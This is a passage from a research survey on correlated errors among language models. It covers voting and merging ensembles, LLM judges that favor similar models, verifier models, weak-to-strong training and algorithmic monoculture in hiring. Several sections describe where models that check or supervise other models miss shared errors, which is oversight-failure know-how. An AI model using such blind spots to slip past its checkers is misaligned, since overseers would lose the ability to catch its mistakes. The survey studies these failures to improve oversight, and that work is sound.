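Mixing should therefore work best with models that are about equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66% on MMLU. When Qwen2-7B merged six drafts, accuracy was 70.7% with three drafts from each model, 69.0% with all six from Qwen2-7B and 71.3% with all six from Llama. In another test, Li and colleagues first merged 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B. Adding Llama as a second model raised accuracy by about two points, but adding DeepSeek's weaker model instead lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

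### How good the final choice has to be

Maryanskyy and two co-authors offer an explanation for the conflicting results on diversity. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that a diverse team produces a better best draft but a worse average draft, so its value depends on how well the final step picks among them. Let M be the average quality of the team's drafts and O the expected quality of the best draft in each set. A random choice gives M and a perfect choice gives O. If the selector covers a fraction s of the distance between them, the expected quality of its choice is

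M + s(O − M)

Suppose the best single model has an average quality of μ, which lies between M and O. The diverse team is better when M + s(O − M) exceeds μ, which happens when s is above the threshold

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

In the Colombian law results, for example, the models' average accuracy was 74.6%, the best model's was 90.5%, and the oracle accuracy was 98.4%. The threshold is therefore 15.9/23.8, or about 0.67. The vote's accuracy was 84.3%, so its s was about 0.41.

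The formula for the quality of the choice only restates the definition of s. To use it for predictions, we have to assume that a selector's s stays about the same when the team changes, and it may not. For example, a judge that easily tells a good essay from a poor one may be unable to rank two good ones.

The threshold also assumes that all drafts from one model are about equally good. That is often false, as in the mathematics competition where gpt-oss-120b solved many problems on some attempts but not others. If the best of several drafts from the single model has an expected quality of O′, and the selector is equally good with both teams, the condition for preferring the diverse team becomes

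s > (μ − M) / ((O − M) − (O′ − μ))

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. With M at 70%, μ at 80% and O at 90%, the original threshold is 0.5. If O′ is 88%, it rises to 0.83.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 tasks in seven categories, including coding, science and creative writing. Each team wrote three drafts, and judges compared the final result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means neither was better. The strong mixed team in the table was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

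| Team and final step | Original win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Strong mixed team, judges pick a draft | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Claude Opus three times, judges pick a draft | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Strong mixed team, members vote for a draft | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Strong mixed team, Claude Sonnet merges the drafts | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku, judges pick a draft | 0.929 | 0.726 |

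In the original scoring, the judges that picked the drafts also scored the results, which favors the teams whose drafts they picked. The second column avoids this by using independent judges, and the strong mixed team's lead over a single Opus answer shrinks by about two thirds. The ranking stays almost the same, but the independent scores come from only two judges, because a third rated nearly every comparison a tie.

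The experiment always compared the team with Claude Opus, which may not have been the team's best member by the judges' standards. If the judges generally preferred Gemini's answers, Gemini alone would also have beaten Opus. The experiment therefore can't show that a mixed team beats its best member. The high score of the team with Claude Haiku is also hard to interpret, because Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, which left the team with two Anthropic models. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance and treat it as exploratory.

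The poor result for merging conflicts with the 2024 paper, in which merging clearly beat having the same model pick one draft. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that merging blends the good drafts with the bad, so the result is no better than the average draft. This explanation doesn't fit Li and colleagues' AlpacaEval results, in which the six models averaged 37% individually and the best scored 53%, but their merged answers scored 59%. The experiments used different tasks, judges and merging models, any of which could explain the conflict.

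### Choosing members for their differences

Designers can also try to choose models that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou, whose comparison of chat replies predicted which pairs of models share wrong answers, call their measure inferred generative-process diversity. It rests on the idea that if two models write in similar ways, a compression program can store their replies together in less space. If C(x) is the compressed size of one reply, C(y) that of another, and C(xy) that of the two joined, the distance between them is

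(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. This distance also depends on how long the replies are and which characters they contain. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each reply 20 times, which destroys the order but keeps the length and the mix of characters. They then used the distances between shuffled replies to predict the real distances. The diversity score for a pair of models is the real distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over 100 prompts.

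Tieman and Markou then considered all 501,942 possible groups of five from their 38 models and took the 200 most diverse by this measure. They compared these with groups whose members were about equally accurate. A group gave an answer only if at least three of its five members voted for it.

| Majority vote, per 100 questions | Most diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
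| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |

Wrong answers fell on all ten benchmarks, and correct answers rose on nine. On the tenth, a set of very difficult expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. Without that benchmark, the average reduction in wrong answers would be 0.9 per 100 instead of 1.3. Choosing groups whose replies differed most in meaning worked less well, reducing wrong answers by at most about 0.5 per 100.

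The benefit depends on the voting rule. When an answer needed four of the five votes, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more reliable when they did answer. Tieman and Markou's method doesn't need questions with known answers, so it is useful for new subjects. But they compared the diverse groups with other groups, not with the best single member.

Turkmen and colleagues instead choose members from their record on questions with known answers. They use mutual information, which measures how much one thing, such as a model's answer, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the correct answer. The method starts with the most informative model and keeps adding the one that contributes the most new information. If a model's errors are unrelated to which answer is correct, its contribution is

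what its answers reveal about the correct answer − what they reveal about the chosen models' answers + what its errors reveal about the chosen models' errors

The last term counts in a model's favor because predictable error patterns can help reveal the correct answer. For example, if two models never err on the same question, any answer they agree on must be right. A lookup table learned from the same questions then maps each pattern of votes to a final answer.

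On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one typical run, the method chose two OpenAI models and then one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google. The four most accurate models all came from OpenAI. Models from the same family had latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 across families. On MMLU, six models chosen by the method had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

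The gain over a single model was small here too. In the runs for which Turkmen and colleagues list individual accuracies, the best single model had an error rate of 16.9% on the medical questions and 15.0% on MMLU. A variant that penalized only overlap between answers did worse, and its error rate leveled off at around 17.3% on the medical questions. Its third choice was a model with only 67% accuracy, so it gave up too much quality for diversity.

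### Comparing the reasoning instead of counting votes

Yang and colleagues built a system to recover correct answers when the majority of models is wrong. It splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges equivalent steps, producing a tree that forks wherever the models disagree. At each fork, an auditor model receives the steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch, and chooses the branch whose reasoning is best supported. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples designed so that a branch's popularity did not reliably indicate that it was correct.

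In tests with four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, this method was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. A model that judged the complete solutions instead was slightly less accurate than the vote in three of the four systems. These judges were small models working on questions with definite answers, whereas Maryanskyy and colleagues used stronger judges and mostly open-ended tasks.

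The auditor sometimes overturns a correct majority. On GSM8K, it kept the right answer in 97.3% of the cases where the majority was right. It recovered about 65% of the right answers that only a minority had found, so it improves overall accuracy if there is at least one such case for every 24 correct majorities.

The advantage also shrank with stronger models. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already about 93% accurate with a majority vote. If every model follows the same wrong reasoning, the tree contains no correct branch.

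### When a diverse group beats its best member

On questions with definite answers, a diverse group can beat its best member when the members are about equally accurate and the final step can identify correct minority answers. Even then, the gains in the selection experiments were only about a point, and they required labeled questions. If those questions show that one model is clearly better than the rest, using that model alone is usually safer, perhaps with repeated runs. The case for a mixed group is stronger when nobody knows which model is best, since even the Colombian law vote beat 11 of its 15 members.

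Voting ensembles should share a larger fraction of their errors than single models do, because voting removes mistakes that only a few members make. Suppose models are wrong 10% of the time on most two-option questions and 80% of the time on a difficult tenth of them, with independent errors within each group. A single model is then wrong on 17% of questions, and when it is wrong, a second model is also wrong 43% of the time. A majority vote of five such models is wrong on 10% of questions, but when it is wrong, a vote of five other models is also wrong 87% of the time. Two companies that each built a diverse ensemble could therefore have more similar errors than if each had used a single model.

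None of these experiments compared the errors of two separate ensembles, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. Tieman and Markou's results show how often the members of one group agree on a wrong answer. For their most diverse groups, the next table breaks down the majority votes by the number of members that supported the winning answer.

| Votes for the winning answer | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Share of these answers that were wrong |
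|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 28.0 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 22.7 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 21.7 | 6.4 | 23% |

Only about one in eight wrong majority answers was unanimous. In the other cases, at least one member didn't support the winning answer, so reporting how the votes split would have given users some warning.

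## Experiments with models that judge or supervise other models

When five models vote, three that agree on the right answer outvote two that share a mistake. There is no such majority when one model answers and a second judges the answer. A judge that would have made the same mistake as the first model marks the answer correct, and the user sees an approved answer where a vote might have shown a split. If developers then use the judge's verdicts to train the first model, they reward it for the errors the two models share.

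### Judges that grade from their own answers

Kim and colleagues tested the simplest kind of judge, a model that counts another model's answer as correct whenever it matches the judge's own. They used the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard as a judge. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones.

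Simple counting explains both results. The judge gives undeserved credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and withholds deserved credit when only the other model is right. So

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share with the same wrong answer − share where only the judged model is right

The table shows an invented example with 100 questions and a judge that is right on 80 of them.

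| Outcome | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 76 |
| Only the judged model right | 5 | 14 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 4 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 80% |

If errors were independent and wrong answers random, a judge of this kind would underrate every model that scores above 25% on four-option questions. Overrating is therefore a sign of shared errors, though hard questions with one tempting wrong option could also cause it. Each judge was its company's best model, so the Helm results can't show how a judge rates a stronger model from the same company.

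### Judges that favor similar models

Most LLM judges read an answer and decide whether it is right. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges on 39 models, using 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured by the chance-adjusted score CAPA. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

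Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this, because more accurate models earn higher scores and also share more right answers with a good judge. Goel and colleagues therefore removed the part of the scores and similarities that accuracy could predict, and correlated the rest. The correlation remained positive for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

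Some of this apparent favoritism may also be deserved. When five judges with access to the answer key graded the free-text answers, most models scored 5 to 10% lower than on multiple choice, but the tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well. Multiple-choice accuracy may thus understate how good those models are at free text, and five of the nine judges come from those two families. But the Llama and Mistral judges showed the same tendency, so this can't easily explain the whole result.

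*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates favoritism from quality more cleanly, by comparing how different judges treat answers from the same model family. Four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each supplied answers to 194 prompts and a judge to compare them in pairs. No model judged its own answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons when the Yi judge decided and 42.1% when the other judges did, an advantage of 7.6 points. A simpler test, whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to those of other families, missed this advantage entirely because Yi's answers were the weakest. That test also makes the judge from the best family look biased.

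The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. It did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human raters' verdicts on a subset of the comparisons, but it shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable the judge found each text. This suggests that judges favor familiar writing, though the analysis can't prove it. Favoring familiar writing is also a separate fault from making the same mistakes as other models, and either can occur alone.

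Newer judges may be less biased toward their own model family. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations written by systems built on several models. On one measure, each judge gave its own family slightly higher marks. On the other, the GPT judge gave GPT's explanations 0.48, lower than the Gemini judge's 0.58. This is a small counterexample because it involves only two judges.

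### When a second model improves the answer

A judge can also act as a filter. A solver model keeps trying until a verifier model accepts an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models and nine benchmarks. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the final answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the solver's accuracy is a, and the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, this is

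at / (at + (1 − a)f)

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong answers, 82% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers, only 69% are right.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the verifier accepted more of the solver's wrong answers, and the gain was smaller, when the two models' written solutions were more alike. More accurate models also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family.

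Factors other than shared error could also explain this. A strong model's remaining mistakes fall on hard problems, which any verifier is more likely to misjudge. An accurate solver also has less room to improve. Finally, strong reasoning models check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a second check by Qwen3 may repeat the first.

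### Learning from a weaker model

Models can also supervise other models by helping to train them. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The student often ends up better than its teacher, and Goel and colleagues asked whether it gains more when the two make different mistakes.

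The data came from the experiment on copied mistakes described earlier, which covered 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their teachers before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, so the teacher's higher accuracy accounted for much of the original correlation. The table gives the average accuracies.

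| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| At least one of the teacher and the correctly trained student is right | 89.2% |

The usual explanation is that the teacher's labels only bring out what the student already knows. To test this, Goel and colleagues divided new questions into four groups, according to whether the teacher was right and whether a student trained on correct labels was right. On questions where only the correctly trained student was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels reached the 71.9% accuracy reported earlier. This supports the usual explanation, because the teacher's labels could not have supplied those answers. Where only the teacher was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels answered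 42.2% correctly, which suggests that it also learned things from the teacher that it did not already know.

That second group is small. The last two rows of the table imply that only the teacher was right on about 3% of questions, so these answers add roughly one point to the student's accuracy. Retraining alone might also have changed some of them. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowledge the student already had.

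Theoretical work offers a reason why different mistakes help. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand from a photo. A weak teacher may rely on the body's design and a strong student on the logo. The teacher's errors are then almost unrelated to the logo, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many labels. If the student also relied on the design, it could learn the errors along with the right answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) similarly links the student's expected advantage over its teacher to how much the two disagree.

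*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) used two datasets about harmless and helpful answers to examine cases in which strong models became confidently wrong where their weak supervisors had blind spots. The covariance between the strong and weak models gave some information about these failures but did not explain them on its own. The strong model's variance was a better warning sign.

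### Nine judges and a hundred people

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested a panel of judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

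Each judge was wrong on 28 to 36% of the pairs, and the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, a similar dataset; AlphaNLI, where judges choose the more plausible explanation; and RewardBench, where they pick the better of two answers. Kohli estimated what independent judges would have achieved by simulating judges with the same individual error patterns.

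| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation in the main test from 0.39 to 0.46. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different model families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

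Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, which explains part of the loss. Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This keeps the effect of ambiguity but removes any other correlation between the judges' errors. The correlation fell to 0.06, at which nine judges would be worth about six votes. By this estimate, ambiguity doesn't explain the further drop from six votes to two. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

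That "something else" need not be a quirk the models share, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard a question is for a model. A pair of sentences that nearly everyone reads the same way may still mislead most models. The adjustment also can't correct for treating the most common human answer as the truth. Of the 51 pairs that every judge missed, 36 were in the most ambiguous third. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the answer counted as correct. Some of these joint failures are better described as minority readings than as errors.

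Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and concludes that the problem is specific to language models. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 for each question. This removes any habit that one person would carry from question to question, so the simulated panels may look more independent than real ones.

### Two models that accept the same false claim

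Gorbett and colleagues studied a simpler kind of oversight, in which two models separately judge the same claim. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. Measuring false agreement, where both models accept a false claim, normally requires knowing which claims are false.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of the false agreement between models without knowing which claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they must have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens, which the paper calls the consistency floor, is a minimum for false agreement.

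Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, they both accept the true claim too. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor, which can be calculated without labels, is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, a model may have accepted "larger" and rejected "smaller", which is wrong but consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed from unlabeled verdicts, because when both models accept just one claim of a pair, their verdicts don't show whether that claim is true or false.

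Two models can therefore share many errors even when the floor is low. In the models' text answers, the floor covered 71 to 98% of false agreement, largely because the models contradicted themselves by answering yes too readily. With a stricter threshold for a yes, it covered 30 to 78%. A model trained to be consistent could have a floor near zero and still share many errors with its partner.

### Reading activations instead of answers

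The researchers also tried using probes instead of the models' answers. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe compares the activity with the averages for known true and known false claims, while another type uses logistic regression. Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, in which case their probes would share fewer errors than their answers do.

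When both methods were set to accept the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for text answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy. The overlap expected from the two error rates alone fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the excess due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on labeled claims, while the models answered without such training.

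The same split explains why mixing model families helped so little. Across all pairs, the correlation between mass-mean probes was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But two of the five families had only one model each. These two models, which the table leaves out, were less accurate and could appear only in mixed-family pairs.

| Pair and probe | Expected from error rates | Excess from correlation | False agreement |
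|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, mass-mean | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families, mass-mean | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Same family, logistic | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Different families, logistic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Correlation accounts for about half of false agreement, so reducing correlation by a fifth reduces false agreement by about a tenth at best. With logistic probes, slightly higher error rates canceled even that reduction. False agreement rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a good pair matters far more than choosing models from two different brands.

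The experiment used fixed claims from existing datasets, and the models judged them without reasoning first. Two models' errors may be more correlated when one checks text the other has written, which this experiment didn't measure.

### Confidence and repeated answers

In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, the models were usually consistent in their shared mistakes. On the science questions where both gave the same wrong answer, an average of about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's gave that answer. Across 265,000 samples from OpenAI models, the correlation between how consistently a model answered and whether its majority answer was correct was positive in every case but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

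Some of this self-agreement depended on where an answer appeared in the list. Ding asked 48 science questions again with the options reordered. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on 56% of the questions, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's did on only 35%. A model can thus give the same letter in almost every run and still change its answer when the options are reordered.

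### Choosing a checker

A checker has to be accurate as well as different from the model it checks. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 100 wrong, and a checker flags every answer that differs from its own. A closely related checker gets 50 questions wrong, 40 of which the model also gets wrong. An unrelated checker gets 150 wrong, 35 of which the model also gets wrong. The unrelated checker misses 35 of the model's errors instead of 40, but it wrongly flags 115 correct answers instead of 10. Which checker is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

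The safest way to estimate how many errors a checker will miss is to test it on questions with known answers that resemble the real work, because neither the developer's name nor overall accuracy shows this. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of judge and model separately. Even with 100 errors to catch, a measured miss rate of 40% has a standard error of about five points, which is too large to tell the two candidates above apart.

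The best checker can also differ by type of error. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model audit a Qwen judge exposed to misleading cues. A Qwen auditor raised the judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% when the cue was an appeal to authority. GPT-4o did better than the Qwen auditor on three of the four kinds of cue, but no auditor was best for all four.

A larger model doesn't always give a better second opinion. Ding simulated a system that passed questions to a more expensive model when the cheaper one's answers disagreed. The system reached at most 36% accuracy on the science test, compared with 40% for always using the mid-sized model, because the most expensive model was no more accurate on these questions.

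Some checks don't depend on another model's judgment. A short program can confirm that a completed Sudoku follows the rules, however hard it was to solve, and tests can catch errors in software. Lu and colleagues found that model verifiers also helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual recall, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. Tests can also be faulty, as Chen's audit of mathematics grading showed, but people can inspect and correct them.

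Where no such test exists, asking the same question in a different form can expose some errors. Asking a model about both a claim and its opposite can reveal contradictions, and reordering the options can reveal answers that depend on position. Swapping two candidate answers is especially worthwhile, since the judges studied by Awuni and colleagues changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order changed. None of these checks will catch an error that a model makes consistently.

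When two models agree, people can also review the claims about which the models are least certain. Gorbett and colleagues ranked agreed claims by how close the less certain of two logistic probes was to its decision threshold. In the least certain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. Checking that tenth finds errors at more than twice the rate of random checking, but it misses errors that both models make with confidence.

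These options are weakest for work that has no agreed measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research contains many such tasks, and that handing it to AI systems could produce more systematic errors that nobody detects. Researchers could plant known mistakes in such work and count how many a checker finds, but a planted mistake may be easier to notice than one the checker would have made itself.

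## Algorithmic monoculture in hiring, lending and deployed services

In the experiments with votes, mixtures and judges, researchers chose the models and combined their answers. Employers and lenders usually choose their software separately and don't combine the results. Their decisions all affect the applicant, so errors they share can harm the same person repeatedly. Shared errors can also lead the institutions, as a group, to make worse choices.

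### How a better algorithm can leave two firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether a shared algorithm can do harm even under ordinary conditions and even when it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but each firm sees only an imperfect ranking of the candidates. The firms choose in random order. The first hires the top candidate in its ranking, and the second hires the highest remaining candidate in its own ranking.

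Each firm can use its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or it can buy an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives every firm that buys it the same ranking.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for a firm's own evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

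| The firm's choice | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluators | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Shared algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each ends up with 61.9 instead of the 62.1 it would have had if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

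The firm that hires second bears the loss. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 71.4 to 73.9, but the second firm must take the next candidate on the same list, who is worth 50.0 on average. If its own evaluators had ranked the candidates again, its hire would have been worth 52.7 on average, because a second, independent ranking sometimes identifies a strong candidate whom the first placed too low.

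Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however good two firms' evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The first condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm does better hiring after a firm that used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

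The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, with three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, sharing an algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, three firms choose among four candidates with values between 0 and 1, and the average value of each firm's hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible in principle, especially if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces.

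The trap also requires an algorithm that is only slightly better. In the example above, the algorithm's figure must be between about 2.14 and 2.22. If it were 3, both firms would average 65.4 and be better off sharing. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of rankings, sharing makes no difference. The theorem therefore shows that a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect.

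### What separate judgments add to a market

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market with many firms. Hedden and Raghavan discuss this model in their defense of monoculture. There are fewer jobs than candidates, and each candidate ranks the firms by their own preferences. A candidate's score is their true value plus random noise. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and candidates accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills every job.

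If every firm has its own equally accurate algorithm, a candidate needs only one score above the cutoff to be hired. With many firms, almost every candidate gets a lucky score somewhere, so luck no longer separates them, and the cutoff rises until only the best can reach it. As the number of firms grows, the probability that the market hires only the best candidates approaches 100%. If the firms share one algorithm, an unlucky score counts at all of them, and adding more firms doesn't help. Separate algorithms lose their advantage if extreme errors are common enough, because a candidate's highest score then mostly reflects luck and a large market hires more or less at random.

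Monoculture has a compensating benefit for the people who are hired. Under a shared algorithm, anyone who gets an offer from one firm gets offers from all of them, and can take the job they like best. Suppose ten firms together have jobs for half the candidates, and each firm scores candidates independently at random. Each firm then makes offers to about 7% of candidates, and only 13% of those hired get an offer from their favorite firm. With one shared score, however bad, everyone hired gets an offer from their favorite firm. Candidates with several offers may also be able to bargain for higher pay, though Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear how much this helps people who are unemployed.

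Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate judgments can contain more information than a single one, but they give three reasons why this counts only weakly against monoculture. First, both theoretical papers assume that firms err independently, which is unrealistic for people and algorithms alike. Hiring managers, for instance, share a tendency to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Second, firms can leave a monoculture when they would gain from an independent view. Third, if firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one. This guarantee is weak, but Hedden and Raghavan say the gap is much smaller outside contrived cases.

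Their remaining reason is that a shared algorithm can itself be an ensemble. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates where the noise in each firm's score was half as large as the spread in the candidates' true values. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of all the firms' scores. They did slightly worse when each used its own score, and worse again when all used a single unaveraged score.

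Averaging also helps less when errors are correlated. In this setup, averaging ten independent scores reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.16, but if the noise in any two scores had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce it only to 0.37. Since language models share many errors on benchmarks, both the ensemble and the separate firms would probably gain less in practice than in the simulation. The ensemble also needs information from every firm. One firm may use a personality test and another may search social media, and a central designer may not find it worthwhile to do both.

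### Exclusion from every opportunity

The best-known objection to monoculture appears in Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a special moral wrong, because other employers may decide differently. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, an arbitrary feature can shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. They consider this wrong even when the people affected don't belong to a recognized group, such as a race or gender. One of their proposals is to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending in a whole sector.

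O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes a job applicant, Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. In such a case, applying to more firms doesn't help, even if the applicant would be good at the job.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared ranking doesn't make every rejection final. Once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is first in line at the next firm. And if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share a ranking. In their example, three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one, and rankings are random. Any given candidate ends up jobless in two of the six possible orders if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations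 if they rank separately, so the chance is one in three either way.

They also reject the argument that monoculture is more likely to exclude an entire social group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. If all the firms use one algorithm, a group of ten is shut out when that algorithm ranks them in the bottom ten. Separate algorithms can also shut the group out, and not only in the much less likely case that all 90 rank it at the bottom. Even a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm prefers someone else. Which system is more likely to exclude a group depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, even if it isn't the same group each time, a monoculture is certain to exclude one. If none is that biased, a monoculture can't exclude an entire group, while separate algorithms still might.

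Another worry is that the same people will lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also reject the same people repeatedly. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings then reverse, B still has no job.

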